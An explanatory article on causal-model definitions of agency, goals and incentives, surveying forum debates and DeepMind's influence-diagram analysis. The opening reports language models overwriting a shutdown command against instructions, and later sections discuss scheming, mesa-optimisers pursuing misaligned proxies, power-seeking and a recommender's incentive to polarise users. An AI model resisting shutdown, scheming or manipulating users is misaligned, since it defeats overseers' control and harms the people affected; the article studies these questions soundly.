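# Causal definitions of agents, incentives and power, and the forum disputes behind them

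## Background: agents, policies and causal models

In artificial intelligence research, an agent is a system that chooses actions to pursue a goal. People, animals and firms are familiar examples. It is often hard to say whether a particular computer program is an agent, because two people can watch the same program and disagree about whether it has a goal.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave language models a series of maths problems and, partway through, told them to shut themselves down. The models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even after explicit instructions to leave it alone. One observer might see a program trying to stay switched on, while another might see in the same transcript a program that training has left with a strong habit of finishing maths problems and no stake in its own survival.

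Some claims about AI risk depend on which observer is right. A system is "scheming" if it is covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want, so a program with no goals cannot scheme, however badly it behaves. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute examined research on scheming. They took the risk seriously but judged many of the methods too loose to support a strong claim either way. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, from a research group that studies agents with causal models, worried that a goal-directed system could become a capable adversary if its goals clash with human ones. A better account of agency might let engineers check whether a system is goal-directed, or build useful systems that are not agents.

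### Forum posts and refereed papers

Much of the argument about agents and goals took place on two websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum ("the forums" from here on). The team behind LessWrong, a general discussion site, launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 for research on keeping very powerful AI systems in line with human values. The sites share a database, and good LessWrong posts can be promoted to the Alignment Forum. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a Q&A page from about 2021, between 50 and 100 members could post there without review. Everyone else's submissions wait in a review queue. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members*, non-members should get a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation if the post is rejected. While a post is in the queue,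 it is already public on LessWrong, and its author can keep editing it.

Before publishing a manuscript, editors at a journal or academic conference send it to referees, usually anonymous specialists, and accept it only if the referees' reports satisfy them. This can take months. The forum's founders thought that immediate publication and rating by readers, which they describe as a kind of peer review, suited a young field better.

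The difference affects how far a reader can rely on a definition. A forum post can be unfinished when it goes up, and critics can reply the same day, so ideas develop quickly and the meaning of a word may shift within one comment thread. A high score shows that readers valued the post, even if nobody checked its proofs. A refereed paper has a fixed text that referees were asked to check for mistakes, though they can miss some. A preprint, which is a paper that its authors put online before or without review, falls between the two.

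Some of the same people write both the formal papers and the forum posts. Tom Everitt of DeepMind, for example, worked with Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) on *Discovering Agents*, a preprint full of numbered definitions and theorems, and helped Hammond and colleagues write a forum introduction to causal models.

### Variables, graphs and interventions

Both of those works use the language of causal modelling, mainly as developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A variable is anything that can take different values, such as whether a storm comes or how high a flame burns. A causal graph shows variables as points, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it. Whether an influence is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. If a variable is added between a cause and its effect, the single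 arrow may become two.

The graph shows which variables depend on which, but not how. A structural causal model adds the how, with one equation for each variable that has its causes inside the model. Those variables are endogenous; variables whose values come from outside are exogenous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example, with three equations:

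- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

Suppose someone connects the gas (1), turns the knob to high (3), presses the igniter (1) and puts the meat on (1). The gas level and the flame are then both 3, and the meat comes out well done (3).

An intervention changes a variable from outside the system. In the model, this means replacing the variable's equation and leaving the others unchanged. Suppose someone forces the flame to low, so that Flame = 1 whatever the gas and igniter are doing. The meat now comes out rare (a value of 1). The gas level stays at 3, because an intervention's effects run only forwards along the arrows. A *soft* intervention replaces the equation with a different rule instead of a constant, as when a mechanic fits a burner that gives half the flame for the same gas.

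In the grill example, someone knows the value of every exogenous variable. Usually nobody does, so the model includes a probability distribution for each one. All the randomness in the model comes from these distributions.

Observing a variable is a different thing from setting it, and the stock illustration is a barometer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* traces to Jeffrey in 1969. Low air pressure causes a low barometer reading and also causes storms. The barometer has no effect on the weather. Suppose that:

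- pressure is low on 20 days in 100;
- a storm comes on 80 per cent of low-pressure days and 5 per cent of other days, which makes 20 storms in 100 days;
- the barometer is right nine times in ten, whatever the pressure.

The barometer then reads low on 26 days in 100. On 18 of them the pressure really is low, and on the other 8 the instrument is wrong. Storms come on 14.8 of those 26 days on average, so someone who *observes* a low reading should put the chance of a storm at about 57 per cent. If someone instead opens the case and pushes the needle down, the reading no longer carries any information about the pressure, and the chance of a storm stays at 20 per cent. In Pearl's notation, P(storm | reading = low) = 0.57, while P(storm | do(reading = low)) = 0.20.

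Setting a barometer's dial by hand shows whether its readings cause storms only if the setting is independent of the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* points out that if an experimenter checks the air pressure first and sets the dial to match, readings and storms will still be correlated, however freely the experimenter acted. Setting the dial by a coin toss removes the problem.

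No amount of passive observation could replace the experiment here. Suppose a rival graph says that the barometer reading causes the pressure and the pressure causes the storm. With suitable probabilities, it fits every observed frequency exactly as well as the true graph does. The two graphs differ only in what they predict when someone pushes the needle. The rival graph then gives a 57 per cent chance of a storm, while the true graph gives 20 per cent. Background knowledge, such as which event came first, can also rule out the rival.

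Structural causal models can also answer counterfactual questions, which are about what would have happened if something had been different. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, Mr Jones's sprinkler runs whenever it isn't raining, and his grass turns green if it rains or the sprinkler runs. Suppose the sprinkler is on and the grass is green. To work out whether the grass would have been green with the sprinkler off, we first infer from the running sprinkler that it isn't raining. We then intervene to turn the sprinkler off, keeping the weather dry, and find that the grass would not have been green. A counterfactual needs more than an ordinary intervention does because it carries facts from the actual case into an imagined one.

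### Decisions, policies and expected utility

So far the sprinkler has had an equation like any other variable. To treat it as a *decision*, one deletes the equation and lets Mr Jones supply the rule. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its action from what it observes; for a single decision the usual name is a decision rule. (A graph that marks which variables are decisions, which are utilities and which are chance events is a causal influence diagram.)

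Utility is a number that measures how much the decision-maker values an outcome. Suppose that green grass is worth 1 to Mr Jones, brown grass is worth 0, and running the sprinkler subtracts 0.2 because it uses water. It rains on 30 per cent of days, and he can see whether it is raining before he chooses. Once he fixes a policy, the model is an ordinary causal model again, and we can use it to calculate his expected utility, which is the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. He has four policies to choose from, excluding those that involve choosing at random.

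| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Sprinkler on only when dry | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 |
| Always on | 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.80 |
| Always off | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.30 |
| Sprinkler on only when raining | 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.24 |

A policy is optimal if no other policy has higher expected utility. Here the first policy is optimal, but there can be more than one. If water were free, running the sprinkler every day would do just as well as running it on dry days, since both would always keep the grass green. A policy can be optimal even if Mr Jones copied it from a neighbour without calculating its expected utility.

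### Repeated choice: the Markov decision process

Mr Jones chooses only once. The standard model for a system that acts repeatedly is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each state, and a discount rate. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The discount rate γ, also called the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1. It sets the weight of later rewards, so a reward one step away is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. An optimal policy maximizes the expected discounted total reward from every state.

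A solar-powered robot, for example, has two states, shade and sun. It earns a reward of 1 for each step in the shade and 2 for each step in the sun. At every step it can stay or move, and moving always works.

With γ = 0.9, staying in the sun forever is worth 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20. A robot that starts in the shade and moves at once gets 1 now and the 20 one step later, for a total of 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. Staying in the shade forever is worth 10, so moving is optimal. If the wheels slipped and left the robot where it was one time in four, the value of trying to move until it succeeded would drop to about 18.7.

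With γ = 0.5 the totals shrink to 3 for moving and 2 for staying, but moving is still better. The discount rate begins to affect the choice when the robot must take a loss now for a gain later. If each move carries a penalty of 3 (rewards in an MDP may depend on the action as well as the state), then at γ = 0.9 moving is worth 16 and staying 10, so the robot should move. At γ = 0.5 moving is worth 0 and staying 2, so it should stay. The better choice changes at γ = 0.75.

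### Ascribing a goal and looking for one inside

Suppose an onlooker knows about the toll but not about the rewards or the discount rate, and sees the robot sit in the shade. The robot's γ might be 0.5, or it might be 0.9 with no more reward in the sun than in the shade. The robot might also have no reward at all and be sitting there because its motor is broken. All three explanations fit what the onlooker has seen, though further trials, such as one without the toll, would narrow them down.

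There are broadly two ways to say what a system's goal is. One is to ascribe to it the goal that would best explain and predict its behaviour. The best-known version of this is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises it as roughly the claim that no observer-independent fact settles whether something is a goal-directed agent, and that one can only ask how well that description fits. The other way is to look for the goal among the system's internal states.

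Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used both kinds of evaluation on one language model, GPT-OSS-20B. They had it navigate small mazes to a goal square and compared its moves with an optimal policy. Some mazes contained a key but no door for it to open. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards it. The move counts alone don't show whether the key was a second goal or the model was following a habit from text in which keys usually matter.

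They then trained small classifiers, known as probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a coarse map of where the model and the goal square were, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. People who want to find goals inside a model will count this as progress, but one can accept the map and still ask what makes a stored location a *goal* rather than just another fact about the maze.

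*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) lists the assumptions behind two ways of identifying an agent's goals. Inferring goals from behaviour requires a formal model of the agent and its situation, and the answer can change with the model. Inferring them from internal states requires some account of what those states mean. Both methods require the investigator to specify the candidate goals beforehand, and it is hard to know how finely to distinguish them. For example, a tennis player might be trying to win the match, or to win it by a certain margin. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure. Arghal and colleagues instead conclude from similar difficulties that behavioural tests need to be combined with an examination of the agent's internals.

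Beliefs complicate matters further. The robot may be sitting in the shade because its map has the sun in the wrong place. An observer can make a fair guess at an animal's drives, such as feeding or fleeing, and infer its beliefs from them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that with language models, the goals and the beliefs are often both in doubt. Several pairings of goals and beliefs may then predict the same behaviour in every situation anyone cares about, and there may be no fact about which pairing the system really has.

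## What forum writers meant by agency and goals, and where they disagreed

### The intentional stance

Someone could predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits, or by reading its program and assuming that it runs as designed, but both would take a very long time. It is much quicker to take what Dennett called the intentional stance and assume that the computer wants to win, knows the position and will find a good move. Dennett counted anything whose behaviour this method reliably predicts as having goals and beliefs.

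Forum writers mostly used the idea as a definition of an agent. In the version that Kenton and colleagues give, an agent is something whose behaviour one can usefully understand as an attempt to optimise an objective. (They also cite a mathematical relative, in which Orseau and colleagues count a system as an agent if its behaviour can be compressed by naming an objective.)

However, what is useful depends on who is predicting. The AI researcher Daniel Filan, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), considered defining an optimiser as a system that people can't usefully predict from its mechanics but can predict by assuming that it nearly maximises something. He objected that once someone has the source code and can work out what the system will do, the definition stops applying, even though the system hasn't changed. Dennett's answer to this kind of objection was that someone who predicted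 everything from physics would still miss a real pattern in the behaviour.

Richard Ngo, in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), made a different objection to the intentional stance. He argued that it works on people and familiar machines because we already know roughly what goals to expect of them. We don't know this for a neural network with a trillion parameters, and a theory of agency was supposed to tell us whether human-style goals apply to such a network at all.

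### The triviality objection

Another tradition equates having goals with maximising expected utility. It rests on *coherence arguments*, which show that someone with inconsistent preferences is certain to lose out in some situations. Suppose a man would pay a penny to swap juice for coffee, another to swap coffee for tea, and a third to swap tea for juice. After three trades he has juice again and is three pence poorer. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Several forum writers seemed to infer that a very capable AI would get rid of its own inconsistencies and so pursue goals, perhaps dangerous ones.

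In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah attacked that inference. Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* puts Shah's argument in three steps:

1. Any behaviour at all maximises some utility function.
2. Not all behaviour is goal-directed.
3. So the fact that a system's behaviour maximises some utility function does not imply that the behaviour is goal-directed.

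The first step has a short proof. For any policy, we can define a utility function that gives 1 when the action is the one the policy would choose after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. The policy then scores 1 at every step, the highest possible score.

Mr Jones's worst policy was to run the sprinkler only in the rain. Here are his four policies again, with a second utility function made to fit that policy. It assigns 1 to running the sprinkler in the rain or leaving it off in dry weather, and 0 to anything else.

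| Policy | Utility from green grass, less water | Utility made to fit the last policy |
|---|---|---|
| On only when dry | 0.86 | 0 |
| Always on | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Always off | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| On only when raining | 0.24 | 1.00 |

The construction needs a small change if the process can end early. Suppose a robot's policy takes it off a cliff at the third step. If the robot turned aside, it would lose one point but could keep collecting points afterwards, so the policy would no longer be optimal. To fix this, the utility function must give no points at any step after the first departure from the policy.

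The second step can be illustrated with a robot that twitches because its motors follow a random number generator. A utility function that ranks that exact sequence of twitches above every other makes the robot a perfect maximiser, even though it isn't trying to do anything. Saying that something maximises a utility function therefore rules out no behaviour, so that claim alone can't support a prediction of danger.

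One response is to let utility depend only on the state of the world, not on the history or the action. Suppose the solar-powered robot shuttles between sun and shade for ever, with no toll. No utility function over those two states favours shuttling over every alternative. If one state is worth more, the robot would do better to stay there, and if both are worth the same, every behaviour is optimal. But the restriction is an extra assumption, and people often break it. Someone who cares about keeping a promise, for example, cares about what happened earlier as well as how things stand now. Shah argued that any such assumption needs its own argument, for instance from what people will choose to build.

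Fernandez accepted the argument as technically sound but thought it overlooked that a system will seem goal-directed to you if you find it useful to model it as a maximiser. Nobody finds it useful to model the twitching robot that way, because you would have to know all its twitches before you could write down its utility function. This returns to the intentional stance, in which goal-directedness depends on the observer. Katja Grace, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), argued that coherence arguments show a pressure towards goals, not a logical guarantee of them. The research group AI Impacts, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, likewise grants that coherence is logically compatible with any behaviour but doubts that pressure towards coherence would often produce twitching robots. For example, training that rewards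 results will tend to weed out systems that run in circles.

These replies seem right, but they turn a theorem about consistent preferences into a forecast about how developers will train AI systems, and the strength of that forecast depends on evidence about training.

### Bottle caps and livers

Filan worried that a programmer might train a neural network to choose actions without realising that the network had itself become an optimiser, picking whatever scored well on some measure of its own. He wanted a definition that someone could check against the code before running it.

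Filan rejected an obvious first definition of optimisation, which counts a system as optimising a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were missing or did something random. Filan's counterexample, which came from Abram Demski, is the cap on a bottle of water. Without the cap, or with a hole in it, the water would probably get out, so the definition counts the cap as optimising for water staying in the bottle. Filan thought this was plainly wrong, since the cap is just a rigid object that an optimiser designed.

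A defender can also require an optimiser to be easier to describe by its goal than by its physical make-up, which excludes the cap. Filan's counterexample is his liver, which is very hard to describe physically. If it failed, he would die and earn nothing, and it's hard to think of anything else a liver could do that would make him much richer. But it would be odd to say that his liver is optimising his bank balance.

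The test can also miss real optimisers, as Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* points out. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who described people who seem responsible for an act even though a hidden back-up would have made them do it anyway. Suppose a chess program is winning a game while an equally strong program stands by to take over if it crashes. Deleting the first program would not change the result, so by this test that program isn't optimising for a win.

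Filan had no replacement definition, but he thought a good one would refer to the algorithm inside the system. For example, we can tell that a procedure is hill climbing because each step improves the score a little.

### Search inside the system

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, took up the bottle cap and gave the definition that Filan had lacked. A system is an optimiser if two things are true of it:

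- it searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans, policies or the like;
- it looks for those that score well on an objective function that is explicitly represented within it.

A planning program counts as an optimiser. So does the learning algorithm that trains a neural network, because it searches through possible settings of the network's parameters. A bottle cap doesn't count, and a network that classifies images usually doesn't either, because neither runs a search of its own, even though an optimiser shaped both. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network that does run its own search a *mesa-optimiser*.

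They also faced another form of the triviality objection, which is that if an observer infers a system's objective from its behaviour, even a brick has the objective of doing whatever it does. Their definition avoids this by referring to the objective the system is using.

The definition based on internal search has problems too. Hubinger and colleagues admit in a footnote that internal search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the coherent objectives that worried them. Ngo thought the definition was a promising start, but asked what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. He also objected that it puts gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small local improvements, in the same class as a person who plans years ahead.

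### Systems that settle on a target

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) instead defines optimisation in terms of a whole physical system, including whatever is being changed, without looking for an optimiser inside it. An *optimising system* tends to move from anywhere in a broad set of starting configurations into a much smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. Flint calls the broad set the basin of attraction.

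His first example is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with an estimate x and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)². The slope of that function is 4x(x² − 2), and each step subtracts a thousandth of the slope from x. If x is 1, the slope is −4 and the next estimate is 1.004. If someone overwrites x with 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84, the next estimate is 2.916, and later estimates fall back towards 1.414. Most programs would give a wrong answer or crash if someone changed a central variable mid-run.

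Flint describes the basin as every number the computer can store, but some of those numbers lie outside it. Starting at −1 leads to the negative square root, starting at 0 produces no movement, and starting at 100 overshoots further at each step until the program fails. These cases are consistent with his definition, since he says that every basin has an edge, but they show that one has to work out where the edge is.

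A building crew sealed in a chamber with materials and a blueprint is also an optimising system, because the crew will rebuild a wall if someone knocks it down overnight. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimising system, because if someone nudges a ball, they come to rest somewhere else. The capped bottle isn't one either. Its supposed target, having all the water inside, is no smaller than the set of configurations it starts from, and a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return.

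Flint thinks there is no answer to Filan's question of whether the liver is the part doing the optimising. The man and the economy around him together form an optimising system, and the liver is a part that the system needs. Asking which part does the optimising is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

Some systems do divide into an optimiser and the thing it optimises, as when a robot moves a vase. A tree has no such division, though it grows towards its full size and resprouts if someone cuts it down. Flint also asked whether a microscopic change could give a system a new target while leaving it just as robust, and called this property *retargetability* (Kenton and colleagues call it redirectability). Altering a few of the robot's memory cells will make it put the vase on a different shelf. A microscopic change generally won't make a ball in a valley roll somewhere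 else, and changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require editing the genes in all its cells.

Retargetability comes close to the everyday idea of having a goal that could have been different, but Kenton and colleagues found it hard to use for locating an agent. Changing almost any variable in a causal graph changes the distribution of outcomes, so seeing that a change redirects the system doesn't show which variable is the decision. Filan's programmer needs to know whether a particular network is an optimiser, and it doesn't help much to be told that the question has no answer.

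### A list of traits and a slogan about time

Ngo doubted that any single property would do. He suggested six, each a matter of degree, and called the combination goal-directed agency.

| Trait | What the system does | What lacking it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and affects it | A detailed model of physics that leaves itself out |
| Planning | Considers many possible courses of action, including long ones | A system that considers only restricted kinds of plan |
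| Consequentialism | Judges plans by the value of their outcomes | A person who follows a rule whatever comes of it |
| Scale | Takes account of distant and long-term effects | An agent that cares only about small, local events |
| Coherence | Is unified behind the plan it judges best | A person torn between two desires |
| Flexibility | Changes its plan as circumstances change | A system that makes one plan and can't rethink it |

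A calculator probably has none of these traits. A GPS navigator is slightly consequentialist, since it reroutes drivers around traffic. Ngo did not claim that the list was complete or precise. The list is more useful for comparing systems than for settling a disputed case, because applying each trait requires already having answered much the same question. For example, to say whether a network considers plans, one must already know what counts as a plan inside it.

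Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, gave the shortest definition in *Saving Time* (2021). He wrote that "agency is time travel", meaning that an agent is a mechanism through which the future can affect the past. For example, Mr Jones turns on the sprinkler because the grass will then be green, and in that sense the later green grass causes the earlier watering.

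Garrabrant did not think that this broke any law of physics. He proposed that an abstract model of the consequences comes first, then the choice, then the consequences themselves. He applied the same idea to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a very reliable predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects you to leave a second, smaller prize behind. The predictor fills the box before you choose, yet your choice seems to determine what is in it. Garrabrant wanted to say that an abstract model of your action comes before the box is filled, and the physical action comes after.

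Standard causal graphs don't handle this well. The detailed facts about each blade determine a coarse description such as "the grass is green", so the natural arrow runs from the detailed version to the coarse one, but Garrabrant needed the coarse version to come first. The slogan also needs qualifying, because the model can be wrong. If Mr Jones's water tank is empty, he will still go to the tap because he pictures green grass, even though the grass won't turn green. His model causes the action, and the future affects it only so far as the model is accurate.

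### Five disputes

By 2021, the forums had several definitions that conflicted on easy cases. Flint counts a tree as an optimising system, while Hubinger and colleagues expect that most plants are not trying to achieve anything. Five disputes underlie these differences.

1. *Is agency in the system or in the description?* In a later review of his bottle-cap post, Filan called agency "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system". One commenter had taken the opposite view, that optimisers exist only in the minds of people who anthropomorphise things. Bubbles in boiling water are born, grow, divide and die much as bacteria do, and on this view we deny them agency only because we understand them. Filan replied that he fully understands certain simple algorithms for choosing among uncertain options, and they still look like optimisation to him. MacDermott and colleagues later took a position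 in between: agency is relative to the variables in a model, so Mr Jones has none in a model of his garden if his sprinkler is broken, though he may have plenty in a wider one.

2. *Does behaviour suffice, or is inner structure needed?* Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) compares two players of noughts and crosses. One works out the best move from the rules, and the other looks up each move in a giant table. They play identically, but only the first seems to have a goal. Ngo also favoured looking inside, because a system can be trying to do something and do it badly, and from outside a bad attempt at one goal may look like a good attempt at another. However, the two players would come apart if someone changed the rules, since the table would go on giving the old moves. So "behaviour" may mean what a system does or what it *would* do, and the case for inner structure is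 weaker against the second.

3. *Does the goal belong to the system or to the process that made it?* A commenter tried to rescue the test that Filan had attacked by saying that a bottle cap is "downstream from an optimizer". Filan answered that the proposal, as worded, would put the earth's crust downstream from an optimiser of the number of Holiday Inns. Ngo separated an agent's own goals from its design objectives, the things that someone or something selected it to do well. Hubinger and colleagues showed how the two can diverge. If every door in a set of training mazes is red, a network rewarded for reaching doors may learn to head for red things, and in a maze with blue doors it will go to the wrong place very competently. Evolution, similarly, selected humans for passing on their genes, and some of them decide not to have children. The dispute matters most for systems that cannot adapt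 by themselves, such as a rock that happens to fit a pipe or a thermostat that somebody designed.

4. *Is agency all-or-nothing or a matter of degree?* Hubinger and colleagues' definition is worded as a yes-or-no test. Flint saw a continuum. A ball in a valley will recover from a push but not from a barrier, whereas a robot that wants the ball at the bottom can lift it over. For Ngo there are six scales, and a system can be high on one and low on another. MacDermott and colleagues rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat, but they also say that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is more coherent than a human and has far fewer options. If so, "more of an agent" may not always have a definite answer.

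5. *Do most goals lead to power-seeking?* The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that survival, resources and self-improvement would help with a wide range of final goals, a claim that Yann LeCun, Stuart Russell and others argued over in public in 2019. Ngo accepted the thesis but thought that it supports a worry about AI only for systems whose goals are large enough to benefit from such means, and which will pursue those means even to extremes. He added that an AI might want power for its own sake, or get it without aiming at it because people hand it over. The word "most" also needs a way of counting goals. If every utility function over histories counts equally, the typical goal resembles the twitching robot's, and there is little reason to expect a common strategy. Goals about the state of the world may give a different answer.

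## Incentives read off a causal influence diagram

The forum disputes were largely about whether a system has a goal. Everitt, Carey and colleagues at DeepMind, Oxford and Toronto set that question aside in *Agent Incentives* (2021). They assumed that a system follows the best available policy for a known objective, then asked which variables it would have reason to learn about, respond to or influence. Designers usually know what they are rewarding a system for, even when they don't understand its internals, so this analysis can warn them of trouble before they build it.

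### Three kinds of node

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph without cycles, in which every variable (or *node*) is one of three kinds:

- a *decision* node, usually a square, stands for something the agent chooses;
- a *utility* node, usually a diamond, stands for something the agent is trying to maximise, and has no arrows leading out of it;
- a *structure* or *chance* node, usually a circle, stands for anything else.

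An arrow into a decision is an *information link*, meaning the agent knows the value of that variable when it chooses. Adding an equation for every node except the decision, and probabilities for the exogenous variables, turns the diagram into a *structural causal influence model*. The theorems cover diagrams with one decision, although choosing a whole policy for an MDP can count as one decision.

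Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the ideas in a forum post with Mr Jones and his sprinkler. Suppose he can see whether it is raining and whether his newspaper has arrived. His diagram has these arrows:

- Rain → Sprinkler and Newspaper → Sprinkler (the information links)
- Rain → Grass and Sprinkler → Grass
- Sprinkler → Water used
- Grass → Utility and Water used → Utility

As before, it rains on 30 per cent of days, green grass is worth 1 and the water costs 0.2. His best policy is to run the sprinkler only when it's dry, which is worth 0.86.

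### Four incentives

| Concept | Question about a variable X | What the graph must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Would the agent do better if it knew X before choosing? | A path that carries information from X to a utility the decision affects, given the decision and the agent's other observations |
| Response incentive | Would changing X change the decision under every optimal policy? | A chain of arrows from X to the decision, after deleting useless information links |
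| Value of control | Would the agent do better if it could also decide how X behaves? | A chain of arrows from X to utility, after the same deletion |
| Instrumental control incentive | Can the decision affect utility by way of X? | A chain of arrows from the decision through X to utility |

The *value of information* of X is the best achievable expected utility with an information link from X, minus the best achievable without one. If Mr Jones couldn't see the rain, his best policy would be to run the sprinkler every day, which has an expected utility of 0.80. Seeing the rain raises that by 0.06, while seeing the newspaper adds nothing.

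The graphical test for this is *d-separation*. It considers every path between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A known variable blocks a path if it is in the middle of a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C). Where two arrows meet (A → B ← C), the path is blocked unless we know B or something that B affects. Rain has an open path to utility through the grass. The newspaper has none, because all its paths run through the sprinkler and each is blocked there or at the rain, both of which Mr Jones knows. The newspaper's information link is therefore useless, and the other tests delete it.

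A variable X has *value of control* if the agent could gain utility by replacing the equation for X. If Mr Jones could choose the weather, he would make it rain every day and leave the sprinkler off, raising his utility from 0.86 to 1. But he can't choose the weather, so we learn little from this about what he will do. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticised an earlier definition of incentives for including events that the agent could not bring about.

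An *instrumental control incentive* requires that the agent can influence X and that X matters to its utility. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain it by giving the agent two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy alone would change expected utility, there is an instrumental control incentive on X. In symbols, for every optimal policy and some decision *d*,

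E[U with X as it would be under *d* | observations] ≠ E[U | observations].

On a dry day, Mr Jones runs the sprinkler and gets a utility of 0.8. If the grass responded as though the sprinkler were off, but he still paid for the water, the grass would be brown and he would get −0.2. He therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the grass. On a rainy day he doesn't, because the grass turns green whatever he does.

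### What "sound and complete" means

The tests in the table use only the graph's arrows, but whether an incentive exists can also depend on the equations and probabilities attached to the graph. Everitt and colleagues say that a graph *admits* an incentive if at least one choice of equations and probabilities produces it. A test is *sound* if no graph that fails it admits the incentive, and *complete* if every graph that passes it admits the incentive. They proved that all four tests are sound and complete.

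The test for instrumental control is sound because the two sides of the inequality are equal when the graph has no chain of arrows from the decision to X, or none from X to utility. In the first case the decision can't change X, and in the second changing X can't change utility. To prove that the test is also complete, we can take any graph with a chain from the decision through X to utility, let every variable on the chain copy the one before it, and set everything else to 0. The best decision is then 1, which gives a utility of 1, but setting X to the value it would have under a decision of 0 gives a utility of 0.

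A designer can therefore trust a negative result without knowing any numbers, but a positive result shows only that an incentive is possible. Suppose Mr Jones can't see the rain and relies on a forecast that is right nine times in ten. When it predicts rain, the chance of rain is about 79 per cent, so leaving the sprinkler off is worth 0.79 and running it is worth 0.80. He should run it anyway, so the forecast is worth nothing to him. If the forecast were right 19 times in 20, it would be worth about 0.03, even though the graph would be the same.

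The tests also can't show which of two incentives is stronger, and they depend on having the right causal arrows. Suppose a decision sets X, and utility always equals X. In one diagram, the decision affects utility through X. In another, it affects X and utility separately. Both diagrams predict the same frequencies under every policy, but only the first has an instrumental control incentive on X. As with the barometer, telling them apart requires an intervention or background knowledge.

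### Predicting grades

The main example of a response incentive involves a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The model sees each applicant's high school and gender, but not their race. In this hypothetical, race influences which high school a student attends, the school influences their education, and their education influences their grade. Gender has no effect on grades.

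Gender carries no useful information, so we delete its link to the prediction. The chain Race → High school → Predicted grade remains, so the graph admits a response incentive on race. If students from one school average 70 and those from another average 60, an accurate predictor will predict different grades for the two groups. Changing an applicant's race would sometimes have changed their school, and therefore their predicted grade, even though race is not an input to the model.

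A decision is *counterfactually unfair* if changing someone's race or another sensitive attribute would have changed it. Everitt and colleagues proved that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when there is a response incentive on that attribute. Without that incentive, a badly made predictor could still treat men and women differently, but it would gain no accuracy by doing so.

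One remedy is to hide the high school from the model, which breaks the chain from race to the prediction. But this also gives race a value of information, because knowing race helps to predict grades only when the model can't see the school. If another input were correlated with race, the model could then use it to improve its predictions.

Response incentives are sometimes desirable. The designers of a system with a shutdown button want its decisions to respond to the button.

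### The content recommender

A recommender system chooses posts for a user, and its designers reward it for clicks. They want it to suit the user's interests, but not to make the user's opinions more extreme so that the clicks are easier to get. The system has a model of the user's original opinions. Its choice of posts affects clicks directly and also affects the user's later opinions, which affect clicks too. The worrying path is:

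Posts to show → Influenced user opinions → Clicks

The graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. Suppose calm posts don't change the user's opinions and get 10 clicks, while angry posts polarise the user and get 14. Without that polarisation, the angry posts would get only 9. Angry posts are the optimal choice, and 5 of their 14 clicks come from the change in the user's opinions.

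Everitt and colleagues' redesign changes the reward and leaves the user and the posts as they were. The designers train a separate model to predict what the *original* user would click on, and reward the recommender for predicted clicks. Utility now depends on the posts and on the model of the user's original opinions. No arrow runs from the influenced opinions to utility, so the worrying path is gone. With the same numbers, angry posts now score 9 and calm posts 10, so the system chooses calm posts. It still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it looks for posts that the user would like.

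The arrow from posts to opinions is still there, so the system may change people's opinions as a side effect, but it gains nothing by doing so. Everitt and colleagues warn that the click predictor must not include the effect of earlier posts on the user. They suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone. The redesign was later found to have a flaw.

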